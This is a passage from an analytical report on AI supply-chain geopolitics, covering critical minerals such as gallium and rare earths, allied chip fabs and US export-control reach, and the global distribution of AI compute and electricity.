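Germanium is also a semiconductor material, but China produces a smaller share of it, about 60 per cent. Optical networks use small amounts of rare earths such as erbium. Optical links matter more as AI data centres grow, because thousands of accelerators have to exchange data.

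Power equipment depends more on NdPr, dysprosium and terbium, which go into the magnets of many wind turbines and electric motors. Grid batteries need graphite and lithium instead. Designers can sometimes avoid rare-earth magnets, but Alfaro and colleagues cite an estimate that an electric-car motor with ferrite magnets would be about 30 per cent heavier. Extra weight matters less in stationary equipment, so some industrial machines may be easier to redesign than cars.

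### Why losing supply is worse than paying more

A chip's unit cost c consists of the gallium it contains and everything else. If each chip takes an amount q of gallium at price p, and all other costs are r, then

c = pq + r.

Gallium's share of the cost is s = pq/c. If its price becomes k times as high and the design stays the same, the chip costs

1 + s(k − 1)

times as much as before.

Suppose, for illustration, that a power chip costs $2 to make and contains 2 milligrams of gallium. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2025) gives a Chinese gallium price of $420 a kilogram in October 2024, so the gallium costs less than a tenth of a cent, or 0.042 per cent of the chip's cost. A tenfold rise in the gallium price would add less than one cent, or 0.38 per cent, to the cost of the chip.

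A manufacturer of ten million such chips needs 20 kilograms of gallium, worth $8,400. Without it, the manufacturer cannot make chips that would have cost $20 million to produce. The loss is more than 2,000 times the value of the missing metal, not counting products delayed by the missing chips. The formula does not measure this loss because it applies only when the manufacturer can still buy gallium at some price.

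Miningmx's *Europe risks missing out on gallium boom* (2026) reports that European buyers have balked at higher gallium prices, even though the reasoning above suggests that manufacturers should gladly pay more for a second supplier. One likely reason is that the company buying the metal is often not the one that would lose most from a shortage. If gallium makes up a tenth of a wafer maker's costs, a supplier that charges twice as much raises those costs by 10 per cent. The wafer maker could then lose orders to a competitor that still buys Chinese gallium, even though the increase would barely affect the price of a finished device.

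### Floors, guarantees, stockpiles and joint buying

A price floor protects a new refinery from being undercut. MP Materials (2025) reports that its price floor agreement with the US Department of War took effect on 1 October 2025. When the market price is below the agreed level, the government pays the company extra. At a market price of about $100 a kilogram, MP expected to receive roughly $8 for each kilogram of NdPr it sold in the last quarter of 2026. It planned to sell about 1,000 tonnes, so the payment would total about $8 million. If the price fell to $60 and the government covered the whole drop, the payment would rise to about $48 million a quarter.

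China could still push prices down, but American taxpayers would bear the cost and MP would stay open. This makes the tactic less attractive to Chinese producers than it was when Western mines had no such protection. A price floor for one company does not help its competitors. More than half of Lynas's output is now under contracts with floor prices, but smaller projects may not be offered such terms. MP's chief executive, James Litinsky, said that most projects now being promoted "simply will not work at virtually any price". Litinsky has an interest in discouraging investment in competitors, but Molycorp's fate supports his warning.

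A protected price is worth little without customers, and a guaranteed purchase provides one. Buyers benefit from having a second supplier, but each would rather let others pay to keep it in business. Metlen has had trouble getting European customers to sign long-term contracts, even though the European Investment Bank is lending €90 million towards its wider investment in bauxite, alumina and gallium. A government could promise to buy whatever the plant cannot sell, or device makers could sign contracts themselves and pass the gallium to their wafer suppliers. Metlen's American customer may be doing something similar.

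Stockpiles buy time until new supply arrives. A stock lasts for

months = stock / monthly shortfall,

so it can be much smaller if some independent production exists. Suppose Europe needs 50 tonnes of gallium a year and can count on 30 tonnes from Greece. A stock of 40 tonnes would cover the missing 20 tonnes a year for two years. At the average 2025 US import price of $580 a kilogram, it would cost about $23 million. Without the Greek plant, the same stock would last less than ten months. Governments would need to buy it before a crisis and set clear rules for releasing it, because companies that start hoarding during a shortage make the shortage worse, as Japanese buyers did in 2010.

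Joint buying can stop companies or countries from bidding against one another, and it can combine small orders into one large enough to use a plant's full output. The Wagerup project pools investment in a similar way, with the United States putting in an estimated $174 million alongside an Australian government lender, the Japanese government and Sojitz. The planned 100 tonnes is twice what Metlen says Europe needs, so buyers in one medium-sized country would probably struggle to use it all.

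A refining plant owned by the United States and its partners could give companies in India or Brazil a second bloc to buy from in a market that China now controls almost alone. They have no such choice in EUV lithography. But if American, Japanese and European customers reserve all of the plant's output through long-term contracts, everyone else will still depend on China in an emergency.

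## Whether factories in allied countries spread control

The gallium plant at Wagerup is a small example of what supporters call friendshoring, in which the United States and its partners pay for production in one another's territory. The largest projects are chip factories. Supporters want supply to survive a war, earthquake or blockade at any one site while China remains excluded. When the US government agreed to fund TSMC's fabs in Arizona, NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, described the purpose as a "reliable domestic supply" of leading-edge chips for American companies.

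A second factory outside Taiwan protects buyers from an earthquake in Taiwan whichever country's law applies to the factory, but it protects them from a government that refuses to allow sales only if that government cannot stop both factories.

### The case for friendshoring, and what partners want

Pham and Scholten support a TSMC fab in Arizona but oppose rebuilding the whole supply chain inside the United States. The fab gives Americans a hedge, while its machines, chemicals and optics still come from several allies that Americans have reason to defend. The two options differ in degree, since by Pham and Scholten's own argument even one fab lowers the American stake in Taiwan.

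Partner governments also want a say in when the group uses its shared position. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) argue in *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, that middle powers cannot afford to copy every technology they import and should instead hold a few positions that others need. They recommend keeping that leverage within allied coalitions and using it as a deterrent, while rarely cutting off supply. Pham and Scholten propose giving export controls expiry dates and clear conditions for removal, to signal restraint and give China less reason to become self-sufficient. They also warn that tariff threats have strained Washington's ties with Europe, where governments must now decide whether to follow American policy on chip exports or set a more independent one.

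A partner can have leverage over Washington too. Intel's newest Arizona fab, Fab 52, should eventually hold at least 15 EUV scanners, according to the blog post *Intel's Fab 52 Surpasses TSMC Arizona in Size and Output* (2025). All of them have to come from ASML, so the Dutch government could slow a factory that American politicians regard as domestic. But ASML gets light sources from its subsidiary in California, and the Dutch government would risk losing them if it stopped sales to Intel. This mutual leverage makes both governments cautious, but the Netherlands has far more to lose from a wider trade dispute.

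### What the new factories make

| Plant | Generation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Installing equipment; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Equipment due in September 2027; production by the end of the decade |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | 12–28 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
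| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm | Production due in 2028 |
| TSMC Dresden | 12–28 nm | Under construction; 40,000 wafers a month planned |
| Samsung Texas | 2 nm | Planned for Tesla's AI6 chip |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | 18A, Intel's most advanced | Making Intel's own processors |
| Rapidus, northern Japan | 2 nm | Prototypes made; volume production planned for 2027 |

The Arizona dates come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and TSMC's October earnings call, which 张 reproduces in *台积电法说会*. TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona fab on 4 December but gave no date for production there. Its plans for the state now total $265 billion.

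Only one of TSMC's overseas fabs, in Arizona, makes leading-edge chips today, and it is small beside the company's plants in Taiwan. *Intel's Fab 52 Surpasses TSMC Arizona* puts the Arizona fab's output at about 20,000 wafers a month, the middle of the 10,000 to 30,000 range given by Industrial Info, a market research firm. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) projects that TSMC as a whole will be making 90,000 wafers a month at 2 nanometres and 180,000 at 3 nanometres by the end of 2026. Adding Arizona's 20,000 gives 290,000, so Arizona's share is about 7 per cent, or 4 to 10 per cent across Industrial Info's range. The true share is lower because this total leaves out the 4- and 5-nanometre wafers that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

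According to the City of Phoenix, Arizona should have around 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below once the company completes the fabs it has announced. TrendForce reported the same percentage in 2025, when TSMC's planned investment in the state was smaller, at $165 billion. TSMC may therefore expect its most advanced capacity in Taiwan to grow about as fast as Arizona's. On the October call, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad.

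The overseas fabs cost more to run. TSMC expects them to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in the next few years. A 2-point reduction would be about $1.1 billion, and a 4-point reduction about $2.1 billion, on the $53.3 billion of revenue it forecast for the last quarter of 2026. TSMC can easily bear this while its gross margin is about 66 per cent, but a company with thinner profits would need larger subsidies or customers willing to pay more.

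If Taiwan's fabs stopped, companies that had already booked output from Arizona would still get their chips, but other buyers could not switch to it. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) relays a report that customers have already booked all of the output of four American fabs, three of which have not produced anything yet.

### Suppliers other than TSMC

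More fabs have not so far led to more suppliers. TSMC has kept its lead over other contract chipmakers while building abroad, and its share of the market reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Wei told investors that the company did not want to leave any business to others.

Intel has the most capacity of the alternatives. Its Fab 52 can process about twice as many wafers a month as TSMC's first Arizona fab, according to TrendForce's *Intel Fab 52 Reportedly Rivals TSMC Arizona Phase 1 and 2* (2025). Intel's yields were lower than TSMC's, however, so a smaller share of its chips worked. The fab's first main product was Panther Lake, a processor for Intel's own laptop business. Intel becomes a second source for Nvidia or Google only when it has made their accelerators in volume, which requires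 redesigning the chips for Intel's process and months of testing.

Elon Musk said in 2025 that Samsung's Texas fab would be dedicated to Tesla's AI6 chip, according to TrendForce. The order helps Samsung gain experience, but a fab reserved for one customer does little for others. Rapidus, which the Japanese government supports heavily, is building on 2-nanometre technology from IBM. It would be the first Japanese-owned supplier of leading-edge logic chips in many years, but it has no customers or production experience from earlier chip generations.

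The plants in Kumamoto and Dresden make chips of the 12- to 28-nanometre generations for cars, cameras and industrial equipment. Leading AI accelerators are not made with these generations. Kumamoto's second fab should change this for Japan in 2028 by bringing 3-nanometre production to the country, though under TSMC's ownership.

### Packaging and memory

Wafers made in Arizona must be cut into chips and joined to memory before a data centre can use them. In May 2026 the wafers still went to Taiwan for this, according to *TSMC's Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026), a post on Borecraft, a blog that relies on trade reports. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, GeekRadar reports. Until advanced packaging is available outside Taiwan, a blockade of the island would leave finished wafers stuck in Phoenix.

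Other companies may fill part of the gap. Nvidia plans to package and test chips in Arizona with Amkor, an American company, and SPIL, a Taiwanese one, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would still have to come from elsewhere. SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana to stack and package HBM, but it will use memory dies from South Korea. Moving every step to the United States would thus take several companies, and the country couldn't finish an accelerator alone until the slowest of them was ready.

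Wafers processed in Europe can give European buyers very little protection if the chips are packaged elsewhere, as happened with the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia. The company, which has a Chinese owner, makes simple car chips that cost a few cents, largely on European wafers. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of its main decisions. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers faced shortages within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

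### Who can stop a plant's sales

At least four parties can stop sales from an allied fab. The owner can refuse an order or withdraw the engineers who keep the process running. TSMC guards this power closely. When it discussed using a fab planned by a customer in the Musk-linked Terafab project, Wei insisted that TSMC operate it. The host government can block exports under its own law. Machine suppliers can withhold parts and service. Pham and Scholten also mention reports that ASML and TSMC can remotely disable scanners in Taiwan if an invader seizes them. The US government can apply the foreign direct product rule to goods made abroad.

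Washington is also the host government for factories in Arizona, so it needs no special rule to control their exports. A chip shipped from Phoenix to India is an ordinary American export. Moving production from Taiwan to Arizona makes it safer from Chinese attack but puts it under more direct American control.

A hypothetical shipment shows how the rule works when the plant is elsewhere. Suppose that in 2028 a Japanese company designs an AI accelerator, has it made in Kumamoto and sells it to a Chinese company for a data centre in Malaysia. No American company buys or sells anything. An American official would reason as follows:

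1. The chip was made in Japan and never enters the United States, so the ordinary rules on American exports do not cover it.
2. The fab etches or inspects its wafers with American machines. If a machine essential to production is itself a product of listed American technology, everything the fab makes with it passes the rule's test for American technology. American design software can have the same effect.
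3. The chip is powerful enough to be on the US list of restricted accelerators.
4. The buyer has its headquarters in China, and the rule covers such buyers even when the data centre is in another country.
5. American export law therefore applies, and the Japanese seller needs an American licence. It may need a Japanese one as well.
6. If the seller ships without a licence, Washington can fine it or blacklist it. A blacklisted fab would lose access to American machines, spare parts and software.

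Washington could claim authority over the chip even if it contained no American parts, because the claim depends on how the fab made it. If the same chip went to a German company's data centre in Germany, the seller would need no licence, because the rule covers neither that buyer nor that destination. The rule also wouldn't apply if the fab used no American machines or software, but no leading-edge fab outside China is close to that.

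Companies obey US export controls because they could otherwise lose American supplies, and that threat is enough to make TSMC comply. The controls have stopped TSMC from making leading-edge chips for China's largest technology companies, according to *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026). They work less well when a seller does not know who the real customer is, as when TSMC made dies for Huawei. The threat also has less effect on a Chinese fab that has already lost most American supplies.

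### Dutch and Japanese controls on machines

Allied governments can avoid having US export rules applied to their companies by adopting similar controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Dutch government introduced its own licences for advanced DUV scanners that September. When the United States applied a new foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted equipment made in Japan and the Netherlands, but not in South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore.

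The exemption lets the Dutch and Japanese governments decide individual licences as long as they make roughly the decisions that Washington wants. Pham and Scholten write that both were pressured into their controls. Both governments have resisted further demands, and the dispute over the MATCH Act is about how much discretion they keep, particularly over the servicing of machines already in China. Their resistance has been about how far the controls should go, and neither has offered China EUV scanners.

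### Pax Silica

The United States began to organise this cooperation more formally in December 2025 with Pax Silica, whose members promise to work together on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, took part in the opening meeting without signing.

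Members agree to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern" and to look for joint investments. The declaration is not binding. It does not require members to share chips in a shortage or Washington to consult the others before restricting exports.

Pax Silica's effect on factories is hard to find so far, because the big projects predate it. TSMC announced its Arizona fabs in 2020, and its first Kumamoto fab was already producing a year before Pax Silica began. Membership has also brought little protection from American controls. When the United States added licence requirements for advanced AI chips in November 2026, Singapore was on the list of affected countries even though it had signed the declaration. For a member that wants an assured supply of accelerators, exemption from such requirements is a more useful test of the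 pact than the number of signatories.

### European leverage and the Hungarian comparison

The European Union has tried to attract factories and to gain its own means of answering pressure. Its Chips Act of 2023 aims to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030, and the Dresden fab is one of the largest projects it has supported. A separate law, in force since the end of 2023, allows the EU to answer economic coercion with restrictions on trade and investment. In principle, these could include limits on exports of European chipmaking machines. But member states would have to agree, and the Netherlands would bear much of the cost.

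The Dresden factory could strengthen Europe's position over time if European companies learned from it. Hungary's experience with electric-car batteries suggests they may not. Its government attracted Chinese and Korean manufacturers with generous support. The Chinese company CATL, for example, announced a €7.3 billion plant in Debrecen in 2022 and is receiving some €800 million in grants, tax allowances and infrastructure.

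*Hosting is not capturing* (Bartha, 2026) tests whether Hungary's battery firms were moving up to more valuable work. It follows the country's largest companies from 2010 to 2024 and compares the battery firms with established foreign-owned exporters and with domestic companies. If the battery firms had been moving up, they would have kept a growing share of the value of what they sold, even after recovering from the losses of the construction years, and moved from making cells into better-paid stages of production.

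Bartha finds neither. The industry grew enormously but stayed in the lowest-value stage and did not cover its own costs. Battery production replaced car assembly in the same dependent position. The subsidy terms help explain this. Companies had to invest a certain amount, earn revenue and keep workers, while research and similar activities were only factors for officials to consider. The scheme also included an instrument that tied support to building capabilities, but it went unused.

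The data end in 2024, when many plants were new, and Bartha does not claim to measure whether Hungarians learned anything that doesn't appear in company accounts. Knowledge can spread through workers who change jobs and through local suppliers. But according to earlier research that Bartha reviews, this happens less when a foreign parent owns the whole plant, builds it from scratch and directs it from abroad.

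TSMC's Arizona fabs fit that description, but they differ from the Hungarian plants. The first fab does some of the most demanding work in the industry, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan. TSMC also plans a research centre there, and the United States has Intel, several large toolmakers and most of the major chip designers, all of which can hire people who trained at TSMC. In Kumamoto and Dresden, TSMC shares ownership with local customers, including Sony in Japan and Bosch and Infineon in Germany. Bartha's review suggests that shared ownership should help local suppliers learn, but at Dresden they would learn to make older chips.

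The Hungarian subsidies also suggest that a host government could tie support to training, local suppliers or research, and pay part of it only when these materialise. A government that pays only for wafer production will probably get just that, and only for as long as the owner wants to make wafers there.

### Several locations in one bloc

For now, friendshoring is spreading chip production across several locations. It may also create a second or third supplier of leading-edge logic chips if Intel, Samsung or Rapidus wins large outside customers. But it has not spread control across several blocs, because the US government can stop sales from every one of these plants, either directly or through its control over the machines they use.

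Suppose an Indian company buys 100 wafers a month, 70 from Taiwan and 30 from Arizona. If an earthquake stops production in Taiwan, the company still gets 30. If the US government blocks sales to the company, it gets none, because the Arizona wafers are American exports and the Taiwanese wafers fall under the foreign direct product rule. Moving production of 20 of the Taiwanese wafers to Kumamoto, Japan, would leave the company with 50 after the earthquake, but the US could still block all 100.

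Allied supply would become independent of the United States only if a partner government licensed a sale that Washington opposed and companies went ahead with it. Government support alone would probably not persuade companies to make such a sale. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply, but most large ones left Iran anyway because they valued their American business more. Chipmakers have even stronger reasons to obey Washington, since they would lose machines and software as well as customers.

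One country could hardly manage such a break alone. The Netherlands lacks leading-edge fabs, and Japan depends on TSMC and imported EUV scanners. A joint break by Europe, Japan and South Korea would be more credible, because together they make lithography machines, most of the important chemicals and most HBM. Japanese companies also make many of the other machines a fab needs. The group would still have to replace American design software, some inspection tools and the Californian light sources in ASML's scanners. It would also need TSMC's cooperation or a successful Rapidus or Samsung. Fabs could keep running for a while on the American equipment they already had, and the group would have more time to find replacements if it had stocked spare parts and trained its own service engineers in advance.

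## Where data centres and their power are being built

Data centres should be easier to spread across blocs than chip factories, and many governments now support building them at home, often to depend less on foreign companies. But most AI computing power is in the United States, and the American share is rising.

### Where the chips have gone

Since 2022, an estimated 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself, and the remaining 18 per cent to the rest of the world. These estimates, derived from customs records and published in October 2026, come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In the first half of 2026, the United States took 78 per cent of new computing power, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

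Because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, researchers can follow them from there through trade records and then add China's own production. But the records are hard to interpret because the product codes most countries share put AI chips in the same category as other circuits (Federal Reserve, 2026). The United States has a more detailed code for GPUs, yet imports under it fall far below what TSMC makes for Nvidia, probably because most GPUs cross the border inside graphics cards or servers. Researchers therefore have to judge how much of a server shipment is AI hardware.

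Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, finds that these products made up 23 per cent of US imports in 2025. Imports of them had grown by 73 per cent since 2023, while other imports had grown by 3 per cent. Taiwan and Mexico accounted for about half of US trade in these products. Mexico is both a large buyer and a large seller, so a researcher could easily count the same chip twice.

China's share of chips is about 18 per cent, but its share of computing power is only 10 per cent, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026 were in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

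### Who owns the chips

American companies also own many of the chips in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these came from TPUs, accelerators that Google designs itself. Google therefore depends less on Nvidia than its competitors do, but it still needs Taiwanese factories.

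The ownership estimate is based on sales instead of customs records. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's AI revenue and the prices of its different chip models to estimate how many chips the company sold. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 7 million GPUs of its two latest generations by October 2025. It then estimates how many chips each owner has, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centres.

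These figures give a rough concentration index, the sum of the squared shares. If Google owns 25 per cent and the other four companies split the remaining 46 equally, the index is about 1,150, and an unequal split would raise it. Counting all American owners as one supplier gives at least 71², or about 5,000. A customer can therefore choose between several cloud companies, but would lose most of them if the US government ordered American companies to stop serving it.

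Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A German or Indian company can also rent chips in a distant data centre, but it then depends on the owner's willingness to keep serving it.

### Why estimates of China's share differ

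| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Known GPU clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Chips by destination since 2022, from customs and production data | 72% | about 10% |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% |

All three estimates are from Epoch AI. They agree closely on the United States, but the highest figure for China is almost three times the lowest.

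Smuggling probably explains much of the gap between 5 and 10 per cent, because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total at around 20 million. If Chinese companies legally owned 5 per cent of that, or 1 million, adding the median would raise their share to about 8 per cent. The low and high estimates would give about 6 and 13 per cent.

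Customs records can show some of this trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A researcher using the Chinese records would place those servers in China, but one starting from Nvidia's sales might assign them to the original buyer. The estimates also cover different periods, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

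The ownership figures also leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which a count by location would assign to the host country. The 36,000 Nvidia chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia, for example, would count as Malaysian. Excluding them from China's total understates what Chinese developers can use, but not what Beijing can control, because Malaysia and the United States can both cut off access.

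### What 775 projects show about independence

Richardson and colleagues' study of data centres outside the United States tests whether building locally brings local control. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, worth $360 billion. They asked an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies, then checked the results by hand. The total includes planned projects as well as working ones.

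The researchers treated a company as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. They recorded lenders, owners and hardware suppliers separately, as companies with some role in the project. The table gives shares of investment value.

| | All projects | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| American operator | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese operator | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic operator | 11% | 19% |
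| No operator identified | 36% | 25% |
| American company in any role | 68% | 93% |

Domestic companies operate a larger share of AI projects than of data centres in general, but American companies are also more involved in AI projects. Local operators often still depend on American equipment. Every AI project whose GPU type could be identified used an American design. Chinese projects may disclose their chips less often, so this finding is strongest for projects outside China.

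The search method could have biased the result in either direction. Searching for sovereign projects should favour those with domestic operators, which makes the high American share more striking. But searching for partnerships with large companies probably brought in more projects with foreign operators. A bigger limitation is that investment value is a rough guide to computing power, since construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts.

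Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim legal authority over 76 per cent of the world's computing power. They count the 54 per cent on American soil, a figure from the market researcher Synergy, plus 48 per cent of the rest. Their estimate for AI data centres is 80 per cent. The newer customs estimate puts 72 per cent in the United States, 10 per cent in China and 18 per cent in other countries. That gives a similar total of 82 per cent if American companies run none of China's share and 56 per cent of the other countries' share.

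Few countries have both American and Chinese operators. Among operators with a known nationality and investment value, all were American in 26 countries and all were Chinese in eight. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both, and American companies had the larger share of the investment in most of these. If American cloud companies left Kenya, customers there might still be able to switch to a Chinese one, provided it had enough spare capacity. In most countries, customers would have to look abroad.

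A cutoff of data centre services takes effect much sooner than a cutoff of chip sales. If Washington stops Nvidia from selling to a country, the chips already there keep working until they wear out or become too slow to be worth running. If Washington orders an American operator to stop serving a customer, the customer can lose access the same day. A government that replaces an American operator with a domestic one gains time, even if it keeps buying American chips.

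Across the whole supply chain, a company's nationality can also differ from where it operates. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which countries have a position in each. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one involves production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to give a government control.

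### New sites outside the United States and China

Only 32 countries had data centres with the computing power for advanced AI development, according to University of Oxford research cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). India had at least five such centres and Japan at least four, while Africa and South America had almost none. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work.

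The Gulf states have some of the most ambitious plans. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42, OpenAI, Oracle and other partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would run it. Abu Dhabi would supply the site for the wider campus and power it with nuclear, solar and gas, while American companies would supply the chips and run the machines.

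In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The combined maximum of 70,000 chips was about 1 per cent of the 7 million GPUs that Nvidia said it had shipped by the previous month. Gulf companies need further licences to keep expanding, so they have a reason to keep following the rules after their first chips arrive.

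India also attracts American owners. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion data-centre hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam, to be built over five years. But Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of existing or planned projects in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Some may have Indian operators, and others may not have named one yet. Any that buy Nvidia chips will still depend on American export policy for replacements.

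Malaysia's data centres have both Chinese and American customers, but the licensing rule of November 2026 threatens their business with the Chinese companies.

Plans are a poor guide to how much capacity will open. Setbacks such as delays, cancellations and trouble finding customers affected 12 per cent of projects in the 775-centre study. The rate was 30 per cent in Malaysia, 27 per cent in Ireland, 25 per cent in France and the Netherlands, 18 per cent in Japan and 10 per cent in India. Dutch projects often ran into environmental rules. These rates depend on what local newspapers and companies reported, so a low rate could reflect either good planning or little publicity.

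Nvidia and other companies now sell "sovereign" AI systems to governments. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these deals to the twentieth-century concessions under which foreign companies produced Middle Eastern oil. Host countries expected modernisation and growth, but the foreign companies kept control of the technology. The paper recommends measuring how much technology the seller actually transfers.

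Governments would gain less from taking over data centres than they did from taking over oil. A nationalised oilfield can produce for decades if the new owner keeps enough skilled engineers, but newer chips soon outperform those in a nationalised data centre. The government would control today's computing power but could lose access to the next generation of chips.

### Chinese accelerators abroad

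Chinese accelerators would give third countries a second bloc to buy from, whereas more local ownership of Nvidia chips would not. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, but the minister's office withdrew the statement within a day. Earlier that month, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them.

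Such a warning weakens the protection that Chinese chips offer. A Malaysian bank with American customers would have to consider possible penalties before buying them, so both Beijing and Washington could stop its supply of Ascend chips. A company with no American business could worry less, and for it the chips may add an independent source.

Huawei also has few chips to spare. The 18 per cent of the world's computing power outside the United States and China equals about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, out of 20 million. Exporting all of Huawei's 2026 output, 0.88 million, would add about a quarter to that. Exporting a tenth of it would add about 2.5 per cent and leave fewer chips for Chinese developers, who are already short of them.

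Chinese cloud companies could offer access to computing power without exporting many chips to local owners. In the 775-centre study, the projects they operated as Chinese investments abroad made up 6 per cent of all projects but only about 1 per cent of the total value. Most were in African and South Asian countries such as Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Customers there can get ordinary cloud services from Chinese companies, but the study found almost no AI investment behind those services.

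### Why electricity is a different kind of bottleneck

No single supplier could refuse electricity to everyone, but getting enough of it to a particular site takes time. Cruzes (2026), an engineer at the network-equipment company Ciena, points out in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* that companies can install computing equipment much faster than utilities can extend grids, build substations and obtain permits. He distinguishes legal control over AI from the practical ability to run it. A government may own a data centre and still lack the electricity to run all its chips.

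Power shortages should disperse the running of AI models sooner than their training. Training a large model requires thousands of accelerators to exchange data with very little delay, so a developer cannot easily divide the work among many small sites with spare power. To answer users' questions, a company can run copies of a model in several places, but it wants them close to users. It can move tasks such as overnight data analysis more freely.

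A developer in the United States can avoid the five-year wait for a grid connection by generating its own power, but then it has to wait for a turbine. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. In late 2025 GE Vernova was already taking orders for delivery in 2029. Large transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the data centre, often take more than two years to arrive.

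Suppose a developer orders everything at once. A grid connection takes five years, a turbine four and a transformer two and a half. The site opens after five years if it uses the grid and after four if it has its own turbine. Getting the transformer a year earlier would not change either date. A foreign site that has a grid connection and lacks only a transformer could open after two and a half years.

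Turbines are a weaker chokepoint than EUV scanners, although all three large turbine makers are in the United States or a partner country. A turbine that has been delivered keeps running, and a buyer who cannot get one has alternatives, including solar panels and batteries from China. Those alternatives bring a dependence on Chinese minerals and manufacturing, but a country that can choose between allied turbines and Chinese solar equipment has two blocs to buy from. No country has that choice for EUV scanners.

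China builds power plants much faster than the United States. It added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 50 in the United States. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce their full output only part of the time, so the gap in electricity generated by the new plants is smaller than the gap in capacity. Even so, China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

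By a rough calculation, the United States has more chips than it can quickly power, while China is adding far more power than its chips need. If 78 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output went to American data centres and each H100-equivalent needed 1 kilowatt, those chips would need about 18 gigawatts, more than a third of the capacity the United States added in 2024. Even if Huawei's less efficient chips needed 3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, its whole output would need only 2.6 gigawatts, or 0.6 per cent of what China added.

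The American share of chips rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, though it should be falling if power were the main limit on where chips go. American companies may have secured sites and power years in advance, so today's waiting times would affect the share only later. Customs records also show when chips arrive, not when their owners switch them on, so some of the new chips in the United States could be waiting for electricity.

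### The Strait of Hormuz

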